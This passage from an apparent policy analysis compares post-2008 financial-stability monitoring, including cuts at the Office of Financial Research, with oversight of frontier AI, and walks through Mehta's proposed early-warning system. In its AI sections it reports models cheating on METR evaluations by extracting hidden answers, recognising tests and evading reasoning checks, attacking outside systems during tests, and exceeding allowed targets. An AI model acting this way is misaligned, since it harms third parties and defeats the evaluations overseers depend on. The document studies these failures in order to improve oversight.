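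Officials did not fully agree afterwards on how bad the episode had been. Perli described a notable loss of liquidity, while the Office of Financial Research's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) concluded that the Treasury market had functioned well. Both descriptions are fair, because trading became costlier but dealers kept trading and the Federal Reserve did not have to buy anything. It is less clear that the repairs were the reason the market held up. The President suspended most of the new tariffs on 9 April, after a week, so it is unknown how the market would have handled another week of selling. Most Treasury repo was still outside the clearing rule, and some dealers were already reporting pressure on their balance sheets.

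### Growth first at FSOC

By then FSOC, which was supposed to use the data, saw its job differently. Scott Bessent, who became Treasury Secretary in January 2025 and so chairs FSOC, argues that economic growth underpins financial stability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* (2026), by February 2026 FSOC under Bessent had published no reports on particular stability topics, had narrowed its annual report, and had cut its own budget and OFR's. It was also asking regulators to look for rules that impose undue burdens.

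FSOC's priorities under Bessent still include stability work, such as making the Treasury market more resilient and protecting the financial system from cyberattacks, according to *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026). The council also wants banks to adopt AI, and the official who runs its office has said that reluctance to innovate "can become a source of financial stability risk", according to *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (Treasury Department, 2026).

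Bessent argues that growth raises household incomes, which gives households sounder finances and means fewer of them default. A growing economy can also better afford a rescue. He warns that too much regulation produces the "stability of the graveyard". The Congressional Research Service accepts part of this and adds that rules can push risk towards less regulated firms or lead every bank to hold the same assets.

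But it also points out that households may spend their extra income instead of saving it, and that fast growth came before the crashes of 1929 and 2008. The model of Adrian and his colleagues supports this objection, because cheap credit in a fragile system helps growth while markets stay calm. A council that judges stability by growth will therefore tend to be most satisfied when it most needs to look for risks. Officials can cut wasteful rules and still measure leverage and short-term borrowing.

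### New rules for the stress tests

The Federal Reserve was also rewriting the bank stress test, after banking groups sued over the test's secrecy in December 2024. Since 2020 the results have helped set each large bank's capital requirement. The further a bank's capital ratio falls in the severe scenario, the larger the buffer it must hold, with a minimum of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets.

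In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to base the buffer on the average of two years' test results. In the earlier example, Bank C's capital ratio fell 3 points, from 7 to 4 percent. If the next year's test produced a drop of 5 points, C's buffer would rise to 4 percent instead of 5. Averaging makes requirements steadier and easier to plan for, but when a test uncovers a new weakness, only half of the resulting increase in the buffer applies in the first year.

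In October 2025 the Federal Reserve went further, proposing to publish its models in full and to ask for public comment on them and on each year's scenarios. In February 2026 it voted to leave banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first.

Publishing the models addresses a reasonable complaint that banks had to hold billions of dollars of capital because of calculations they could not check. Outside experts may also find mistakes that the Federal Reserve's staff have missed. But there is a risk, which Bernanke raised in 2013, that banks will copy the official model or move into whatever it underestimates. Inviting comment on scenarios in advance adds another risk, because a bank that knows the scenario before supervisors take its figures can rearrange its trading positions to suit. Supervisors would then learn less about how it would cope with a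 shock it had not prepared for. Silicon Valley Bank failed because of a shock outside the official scenarios, which gave the Federal Reserve more reason to vary them than to make them predictable.

### How far OFR shrank

Press reports have described the cuts to OFR in three ways, which are all correct but start from different dates. Some say that the office had nearly 200 people and will have about 70. Others say that it had already lost half its staff before the layoffs of 2026. A third figure is a cut of 64 percent.

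| When | Staff | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 188 | OFR's annual report, quoted by Kutler |
| January 2025 | 205 | The same report |
| Start of the new administration | 196 | Government Executive |
| End of September 2025 | 109 | OFR's annual report |
| March 2026 | About 100 | Government Executive |
| Target | 70 | Government Executive |

The office shrank by roughly half in 2025, as some staff accepted months of paid leave in return for resigning and others left through ordinary turnover. On 2 March 2026 the Treasury gave notice of layoffs that would reduce the staff from about 100 to 70, as Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports. The 30 percent cut reported in CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) covers only these layoffs, while the 64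 percent figure covers the whole fall from 196 to 70.

The Treasury Department's budget documents also start at 196, but they count full-time equivalents, which measure paid work over a year, so the number may be a plan rather than a headcount. They end at 72, two more than Government Executive's figure.

The Treasury expected the layoffs to take effect by the middle of May 2026. OFR was still working after that, and on 28 May it published a brief, based on the new bilateral data, showing that companies in the same group lend one another about $2.1 trillion in repo, or 16.6 percent of the market (Office of Financial Research, 2026). As of 27 June, OFR's *Press Releases* page had no entry later than November 2025, so it had not announced a final number there. The 72 is therefore best read as the Treasury's plan, not as a confirmed count of who was left.

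The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for the 2027 fiscal year breaks down the office's staff by division.

| Division | Full-time equivalents, fiscal 2025 | Planned, fiscal 2026 and 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 29 | 10 |
| Technology Center | 68 | 22 |
| Research and Analysis Center | 40 | 24 |
| Leadership and support | 52 | 16 |
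| **Total** | **189** | **72** |

OFR's spending on pay and benefits is due to fall from $57.7 million in 2025 to $23.9 million in 2027, and it will lose most of its staff. Other spending, including contractors, data and equipment, is due to fall only from $42.8 million to $38.1 million, so OFR will keep most of its computers and subscriptions.

The Treasury defends the cuts by saying that OFR can get more done with fewer people if it shares support services with the rest of the department, concentrates on its core tasks and uses AI tools, including a chatbot for its staff. Republicans in Congress add that other agencies already do the same work. They tried to abolish OFR in the 2025 budget law, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the clause did not belong in that kind of bill.

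Critics think the aim is to stop the office from finding trouble. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the cuts a "giveaway to Wall Street". One employee told Government Executive that the administration did not want an early warning system because it did not want anyone to point out the risks. The Treasury did not answer the magazine's questions, so outsiders can only infer its motives. The employees' claim that their work duplicates nobody else's is correct for bilateral repo, where regulators had no records of individual loans until OFR collected them.

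Since fees pay for the office, the cuts do not reduce the deficit. The efficiency argument could still be right if 72 people with better software can do what 189 did, but the measures OFR reports to Congress do not test this. They track how many of its public charts it updates and whether it answers FSOC's requests on time. OFR scored 99 and 100 percent on these in 2025, the year it lost almost half its staff. The second target is easier to meet when FSOC makes fewer requests, and neither score would fall if OFR stopped looking for risks that no one had asked about.

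Other monitors shrank too. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) reports that staffing fell 18 percent at the SEC and 14 percent at the FDIC during 2025. GAO warned that the SEC's losses could put its mission at risk, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* (2026). The SEC also has to bring in Treasury clearing. In June 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the banking units of JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, began another round of buyouts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026).

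### How capacity decays between crises

Some of the repairs should survive these cuts. Firms must file daily repo reports whoever runs OFR, and compulsory clearing, once it takes effect, will not depend on OFR's budget. Congress would have to change the law to close the office. OFR launched the cleared-repo collection in 2019 after losing a large part of its workforce, so a small staff can also do important work.

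Skill at reading the data is more easily lost. In March 2020 OFR's cleared-repo records were too new to show how unusual a bad day was. When the Treasury gave notice of the layoffs in March 2026, OFR had 15 months of securities dealers' reports on bilateral repo, but only eight months of reports from the wider group. These records become more useful with each ordinary month that someone studies. According to Government Executive, the data team was already down to a few people before the layoffs began. If they leave, their successors will have the files but won't know which jumps are harmless, such as those at the end of a quarter.

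Monitoring capacity can also weaken without layoffs. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors kept their jobs, data and legal powers, but the thresholds for stricter oversight rose, growing banks got more time to comply, and examiners took longer to insist that banks fix problems. There was a reasonable argument for each change while banks were not failing. The benefits of monitoring are harder to see than its cost in the annual budget, because they are mostly crises that don't happen.

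In January 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill to set minimum budgets and staff levels for OFR and FSOC. A legal minimum would slow the cycle, although it could also protect an office that did poor work, and it would do nothing about supervisors who hesitate. But the cycle is harmful because an office like this takes much longer to build than to cut. OFR grew from 111 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2021 to 189 in fiscal 2025, or about 20 a year. It then lost nearly half its employees between January and September 2025. Growing from 72 back to 189 at the earlier pace would take six years.

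## What financial monitoring teaches about monitoring AI risks

In late 2026, the monitoring of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) looks much like that of American finance in 2006. Developers hold most of the information, several bodies each examine part of it, and hardly anyone tries to combine the parts. US officials spent almost two decades filling similar gaps in finance, so their record is worth consulting. But bank supervisors can draw on accounts, market prices and central bank money, which have no close equivalents in AI.

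### When many firms depend on one model

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" mainly for the dangers of individual models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object that research on financial crises looks at how firms affect one another, and that the size of a single model does not reveal such effects. The threshold could exclude a small model built into critical infrastructure but include a huge one that few people rely on. Their scheme also covers separate models that fail in the same way, and models built into large platforms or public institutions.

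Two Federal Reserve economists, writing in their own names, work out what happens when many firms rely on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study AI agents, which are models that take actions instead of only making predictions. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the loan they would lose and the amount outstanding. The paper adapts this to a single agent:

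**Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius**

An agent's blast radius is how much it can affect. Suppose 100 companies each use an agent that has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, one company a year has a fault. If the faults are unrelated, the chance of more than five in the same year is below 0.1 percent. If all 100 agents run on the same model and the fault lies in the model, there is a 1 percent chance each year that they all fail together. The average is the same in both cases, so an examiner who visits one company at a time will not notice the difference. The shared model creates the same kind of risk as the mortgage security that firms A and B both held.

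Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk, and that governments have to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. The result is strongest for irreversible harm, where it depends on the assumption that no reviewer can stop the harmful action in time. Their numbers are illustrative. Even if they are right, a monitor still has to find out which firms use which model before anyone can limit that dependence.

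### What the measurements can and cannot show

The best-known regular measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long people took to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By May 2026 the leading models were close to the top of the scale, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

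On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update uses longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

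If that doubling time is right, the time horizon more than triples between two issues of a twice-yearly report. The hedge fund data in the Federal Reserve's November 2019 report were three quarters old. An AI time horizon measured that long before publication would be too low by a factor of almost six.

Naam disputes this trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that METR's measure exaggerates what AI can do in ordinary work, because researchers tend to choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google that show models completing much shorter tasks. At OpenAI, the length of task that models finished 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

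Both could be right, much as ΔCoVaR and SRISK can rank the same banks differently. An official worried about automated hacking has reason to care about tasks with a clear right answer, since an attacker knows at once whether a break-in worked. Someone worried about AI taking over AI research should give more weight to the failures of judgment.

Unlike a mortgage, an AI model may behave differently when an examiner looks at it, a difficulty with no counterpart in bank examination. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

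Later models may be even harder to test. According to OpenAI's safety document, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than the previous model of recognizing when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading checks on its written reasoning.

Results also depend on the software that testers put around a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with software that used special features from OpenAI, but 62.7 percent with a neutral version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In the 2009 test, bank supervisors made results comparable by giving all 19 banks the same scenario and ranges of loss rates. Outside testers could do the same for AI by fixing the software, the time allowed and the treatment of cheating, though a model could still recognise that it was being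 tested.

Outsiders also depend on developers for permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary. A METR study released in November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic, was heavily redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account could help rivals or hackers, but readers cannot tell whether a given cut protects a secret or spares the company embarrassment. Investors had a similar problem in 2009, when the Federal Reserve reportedly lowered its estimates of some banks' shortfalls after talking to those banks.

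### Who can act, and how quickly

Authorities have some legal power over frontier AI, mostly in Europe. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), by Pranav Mehta of MATS Research, points out a large gap in these laws. They apply mainly when a company releases a product, so they largely exclude tools that a developer builds only for its own staff, even though developers often use their most capable models internally first. In the United States, neither of the two Commerce Department bodies best placed to collect incident reports can compel developers to file them. One, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models, but in 2025 the government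 shifted its work towards standards and innovation.

Voluntary pledges fill some of the gap. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause in certain circumstances, but a February 2026 rewrite replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. The SEC's supervision of Lehman was also voluntary, yet the agency had more influence over the firm than it used. Pledges can have some effect too. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because of safety concerns.

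Speed is easiest to judge from an actual incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune give the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents had probably carried it out | 9 |
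| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and another outside group publish reports | 46 |

The victim announced the attack four days before the developer worked out that its own systems were responsible. The public explanation then came fairly quickly compared with those in finance. Agencies took nine months to publish their account of the 12-minute swing in Treasury prices in October 2014, and OFR took four months to publish its first analysis of March 2020.

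Disclosure can take much longer. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them in April, at least three months earlier. Two cases are too few to establish what is normal, and they include only incidents that came to light. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* notes that the developers reported several such incidents themselves.

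*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that tests at Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute have also led models to act without permission against other organisations' systems. An AI evaluation can itself do harm, so a public evaluator needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

### Stress tests and dangerous-capability evaluations

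A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether an AI model could do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. Developers and governments use these evaluations for much the same purpose as bank stress tests, to find weaknesses before events expose them. But the two kinds of test are carried out under very different arrangements.

| | Federal Reserve stress test | Evaluation of a frontier model |
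|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scenario | The Federal Reserve, with one scenario for all large banks | Often the developer, sometimes an outside evaluator |
| What outsiders can examine | Detailed records of each bank's loans and trading | Whatever access the developer grants, often less than its own staff have |
| Who sees the result | The public, bank by bank | The developer, and then whoever it agrees or is required to tell |
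| What a bad result triggers | A larger capital buffer, which can limit dividends | Mostly the steps in the developer's own policy |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it was allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

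That is a large improvement if it holds outside the test. But the company wrote the test after learning how the last model had failed, ran it on its own model and announced the result while launching a product. In June 2008 Lehman passed its own liquidity test but failed a similar one that the New York Fed ran. The lesson that an outsider should also run the test applies strongly to AI. Even an honest developer cannot test for a risk it has overlooked.

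A bad result also has less certain consequences in AI monitoring than in financial monitoring. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was the company's first public model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It launched the model on 17 November with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

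This is defensible in principle, since a bank can also hold risky assets if it has enough capital. But supervisors measure a bank's shortfall in dollars, and investors can check whether the bank has raised the money. No one has a comparable unit for safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection a Critical rating calls for or whether OpenAI has supplied it.

The Treasury also backed the 2009 test with a promise of capital, which made the results safer to publish and easier to believe. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a product at its own expense, and a government with no remedy ready may prefer not to know about it. A fund would not solve this, so the lesson applies only partly to AI. Authorities could still agree in advance on the consequences of a failed evaluation, including help with fixing the problem, so that testers have less reason to overlook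 problems.

### Mehta's proposal

Mehta wants to combine the two things that supervisors built after 2008: a view across firms, and requirements that rise with risk. His Macro-Prudential Early Warning and Response System, which he presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026, covers models that developers use internally. He would start with a voluntary pilot and later make the system a legal requirement.

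One half of the system, adapted from a 2024 design by the Federation of American Scientists, routes reports to people who can act on them. "Finders" include developers' own testers, hired specialists, independent researchers and government evaluators. They tell a government coordinator about dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and alignment failures, such as a hidden instruction that changes a model's behaviour. The coordinator ranks each report by urgency and sends it to one of four response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each team has agreed beforehand on responses such as cutting a model off from a network or withdrawing people's access to it.

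When a tester finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, the developer may treat it as a flaw in one product. If a second developer reports the same kind of jailbreak within a set period, the coordinator would treat the match as a warning about the whole sector. Neither developer could find the match alone, just as no dealer in the Lehman swaps example could work out the net payment from its own contracts. The coordinator would also track what developers have in common, such as training data, cloud suppliers and testing software.

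The other half of the system decides how strict the safeguards on a model should be, using three measures. The first is effective compute-at-risk, or ECAR:

**ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. An autonomy score of 1 matches the most autonomous system so far, and a reach score of 1 matches the most widely deployed. The product is a rough estimate of how much damage a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could do. A very capable model with almost no reach would score near zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach score for the most capable models.

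The second measure, cumulative red-team hours, adds up the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It counts each hour in full only if the tester is independent and has complete access:

**Weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)**

Finally, an alignment robustness score between 0 and 1 shows how consistently the model behaves safely when testers attack it or put it in unfamiliar situations.

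### A worked example

Mehta applies the three measures to Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 of a developer's employees use. It has many tools and persistent memory, and can work on long tasks. It cannot deploy code by itself, but it writes to a system that feeds the company's products, which increases its reach.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 3 × 10²⁶ | Disclosed |
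| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

The best estimates give 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵. To penalize developers for secrecy, Mehta would instead use the top of each range, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty.

Mehta attributes this to the developer's incomplete account of the model's tools, which widens the range for autonomy, but his numbers do not quite support that. If the developer fully disclosed the tools and autonomy were exactly 0.70, the upper figure would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is above the line. Uncertainty about reach is enough to put Model X in the top tier, so the developer would gain nothing in this case from disclosing the tools alone.

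The testing record looks thorough until the weights come in.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

Model X is 412 weighted hours short of the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests consistently in simple tests but less consistently during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

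The results lead to four restrictions. The model can send data only to approved places. It loses access to the product system until an independent auditor checks the arrangement. The developer cannot give the model new users or tools, and must have outsiders evaluate it before anyone reconsiders its tier.

Two further features come from bank rules. Like the largest international banks, the most important developers would face stricter requirements, which would apply to all their models. Requirements for the whole sector would tighten when capabilities advance quickly and loosen when progress slows. An index of recent growth in ECAR at the leading developers would prompt the coordinator to consider a change, but the coordinator would still have to decide and give its reasons in public.

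Nobody has tested the system, and its thresholds and access weights are placeholders. Mehta proposes exercises, such as a simulated theft from a developer's internal agent, to measure how quickly the response teams act. The reporting half could probably start sooner, since the teams can respond to a jailbreak without knowing whether a robustness score of 0.62 is dangerous.

### Gaming, capture and false assurance

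Mehta lists seven ways his system could fail and considers gaming the most important. Banks gamed their own models by choosing favourable assumptions to make their assets look safer. Regulators eventually ruled that a bank cannot use its own model to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta would use standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publish the developer's score beside the standard one, and let outsiders audit both.

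The example suggests other loopholes. An independent tester with full access could make up the missing hours in 412 hours of work, but the developer's own team could also do it in about 1,370 hours, without giving any outsider access to the model. The outside evaluation required in the example would prevent this. Mehta also wants to discount hours spent looking for problems that others have already looked for, though an auditor would then have to judge how original the work in each hour was.

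Scoring models against the most advanced system causes a subtler problem. If another developer built an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 without Model X becoming any safer. Even the cautious estimate of its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, well below the strictest tier. SRISK similarly fell when share prices rose in a boom. Mehta sees it as an advantage that the scale moves with the sector, but a fixed scale alongside it would show whether the total danger was growing.

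Developers might also capture the coordinator by lobbying it and hiring its staff, so Mehta proposes a waiting period before officials can work for developers and a record of private meetings. He is equally concerned that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers, punish ones it dislikes or demand hidden access to their models. He would keep models' inner workings and users' data out of the reports, limit by law what officials may do with the reports, and let courts review important decisions.

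He also worries that small developers could not afford to comply, that work would move to countries with looser rules or continue in secret, and that developers might rush to pass a milestone before stricter rules applied.

Mehta's answers deal least well with the criticism that his measures could give false assurance. Ratios and tiers look rigorous, but AI lacks the conditions that make them work for banks. Mehta replies that he is copying the purpose of bank rules, not their exact form, and that pilots should test the measures before anyone relies on them. That is a fair answer for a pilot, but it would not stop a minister or a company from quoting a high robustness score as proof of safety, and banks' official capital ratios looked high before the 2008 crisis.

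### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Mehta himself names four differences between AI and banking. The most basic is that AI has no balance sheet to audit. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, and a loan that one firm reports as a debt should appear as an asset in its lender's books. Examiners can catch errors by comparing the two sets of books. No such rule links a model's capabilities to anything else a developer reports. Evaluators could partly make up for this by checking computing use and records of what agents did, but Mehta accepts that capability would still be harder to verify than capital.

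There is also no market in which traders continually reprice the danger from an AI developer. Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public, but its share price mainly reflects expected profits. A dangerous model that sells well could raise that price, since much of the harm would fall on people other than shareholders. Still, market prices were reassuring in the years before 2008, which limits how much monitors lose by not having such a market for AI.

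AI capabilities can also change in weeks or months, whereas borrowing in the financial system built up over years before the crisis. Mehta would therefore measure recent change over weeks to a few quarters, and tighten controls immediately if a model crosses a danger threshold. This would reduce delays caused by slow rules more than delays caused by people, because an official still needs time to decide whether a surprising test result is an error.

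The largest difference between finance and AI is what authorities can do after prevention fails. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries and the market recovered. No authority has anything similar for AI. Developers can shut down a model on their own computers, and Mehta wants them to prepare plans for doing so, but a shutdown does not help if someone has stolen the model or the damage is already done. A missed warning is therefore harder to recover from in AI than in finance, where a lender of last resort can make up for a monitor's failure to see a crisis coming.

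Nagaraj and Lee add that AI has no equivalent of bank capital. Bernanke's best answer to the charge that stress tests use the wrong scenario was that capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it. That answer is weaker for AI, where a safeguard against hacking may do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. AI monitors therefore need to test a wider range of scenarios than bank supervisors do, and should have less confidence in a passing result.

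### AI as a danger to finance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has been working on the narrower problem of how AI could harm the financial system. Its publications are not binding and mostly concern firms that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that their monitoring was at an early stage. Most collected data on how financial firms use AI, but they defined AI differently, and firms' reporting was mostly voluntary. Few collected data on whether firms using similar models might buy and sell the same assets at the same time, although that is the version of the A and B problem most specific to AI. Authorities asked more often about firms' dependence on outside suppliers.

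In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial firms, on topics such as board responsibilities, testing and human oversight. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes them as a menu, not an international standard. The final version, published on 15 October, dropped earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). In the terms used after 2008, these practices are mostly microprudential, because they help each firm manage its own AI.

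In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, sent that August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey (2026), warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to damage confidence in the whole financial system. He urged governments to support the safe release of models, and firms to prepare for several of them to be disrupted at once. The FSB (2026) said it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", which does not cover deciding whether a developer may release a model. In October, Bailey told the G20 that the safe use of AI in finance would feature prominently in the next year's work, as EFE's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad* (2026) reports.

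In the United States, FSOC has an AI working group. At its July meeting, the council also discussed how AI might affect labour and capital markets, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Much of the danger that is easier to measure comes from ordinary borrowing. The Federal Reserve's November report found that large technology companies often support the builders of data centres with guarantees, leases and long-term contracts. These arrangements could let strong companies absorb the losses in a downturn, as Schroeder explains, but could also leave them with far more exposure than their balance sheets show. Financial monitors have dealt with hidden guarantees before, and they can add these up without understanding how an AI model works.

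### How far the lessons carry over

The lesson that applies most directly to AI comes from August 2008, when officials needed to see Lehman's derivatives contracts but feared that asking for them would alarm the bank's lenders. Questioning a single AI developer after an incident could likewise alarm that developer's investors and customers. If all leading developers filed the same report each month, an authority could ask routine questions without singling anyone out. The law would have to cover developers' internal use of their AI systems, and the reports would have to be short enough for officials to read.

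When Silicon Valley Bank failed, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings on file. The delay in acting on them came from how officials work and had little to do with banking, so the same problem applies to AI, and better evaluations alone will not solve it. Each serious finding about a model also needs a named person to act on it and a date after which restrictions apply automatically. Mehta's response teams would provide the person, and some of his triggers would provide the date.

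In March 2020 OFR had only five months of repo data, so it could not easily tell an unusual day from a normal one. Authorities that want to recognise strange behaviour among AI agents should therefore start collecting records before a crisis. This lesson is weaker for AI than for repo, because records of how agents behaved in 2025 may be of little use for judging 2027 models. Incident reports and records of which firms depend on which models should stay useful for longer.

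The Bank of England's exercise of 2023 and 2024, which compared firms' plans for a crisis, would be cheap to copy. A regulator could ask hospitals, banks and software companies what they would do if their main AI model went out of service for a week. Many might say they would switch to another supplier. The regulator could then ask that supplier how many new customers it could take on in a day. The method should transfer well because it compares plans and needs neither market prices nor a theory of how models fail.

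AI monitors can copy only the preparation behind the Federal Reserve's quick response in March 2020. The Fed's trading desk could act within a day because it already had the staff, systems and legal powers. Developers and governments can likewise rehearse how to isolate a model or withdraw access to it, but they cannot count on a remedy like the Fed's Treasury purchases to repair the damage afterwards.

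The cuts at OFR offer a strong lesson for designing a public AI monitor because their cause was political, and CAISI's change of direction in 2025 suggests that AI bodies are at least as exposed to political pressure. OFR outlasted years of attempts to abolish it partly because its opponents had to pass a law to do so. Mehta proposes that any law giving a coordinator its powers should expire unless legislators renew it, so that a hostile government cannot simply inherit those powers. But such a clause would have let OFR's opponents wait for the law to expire.
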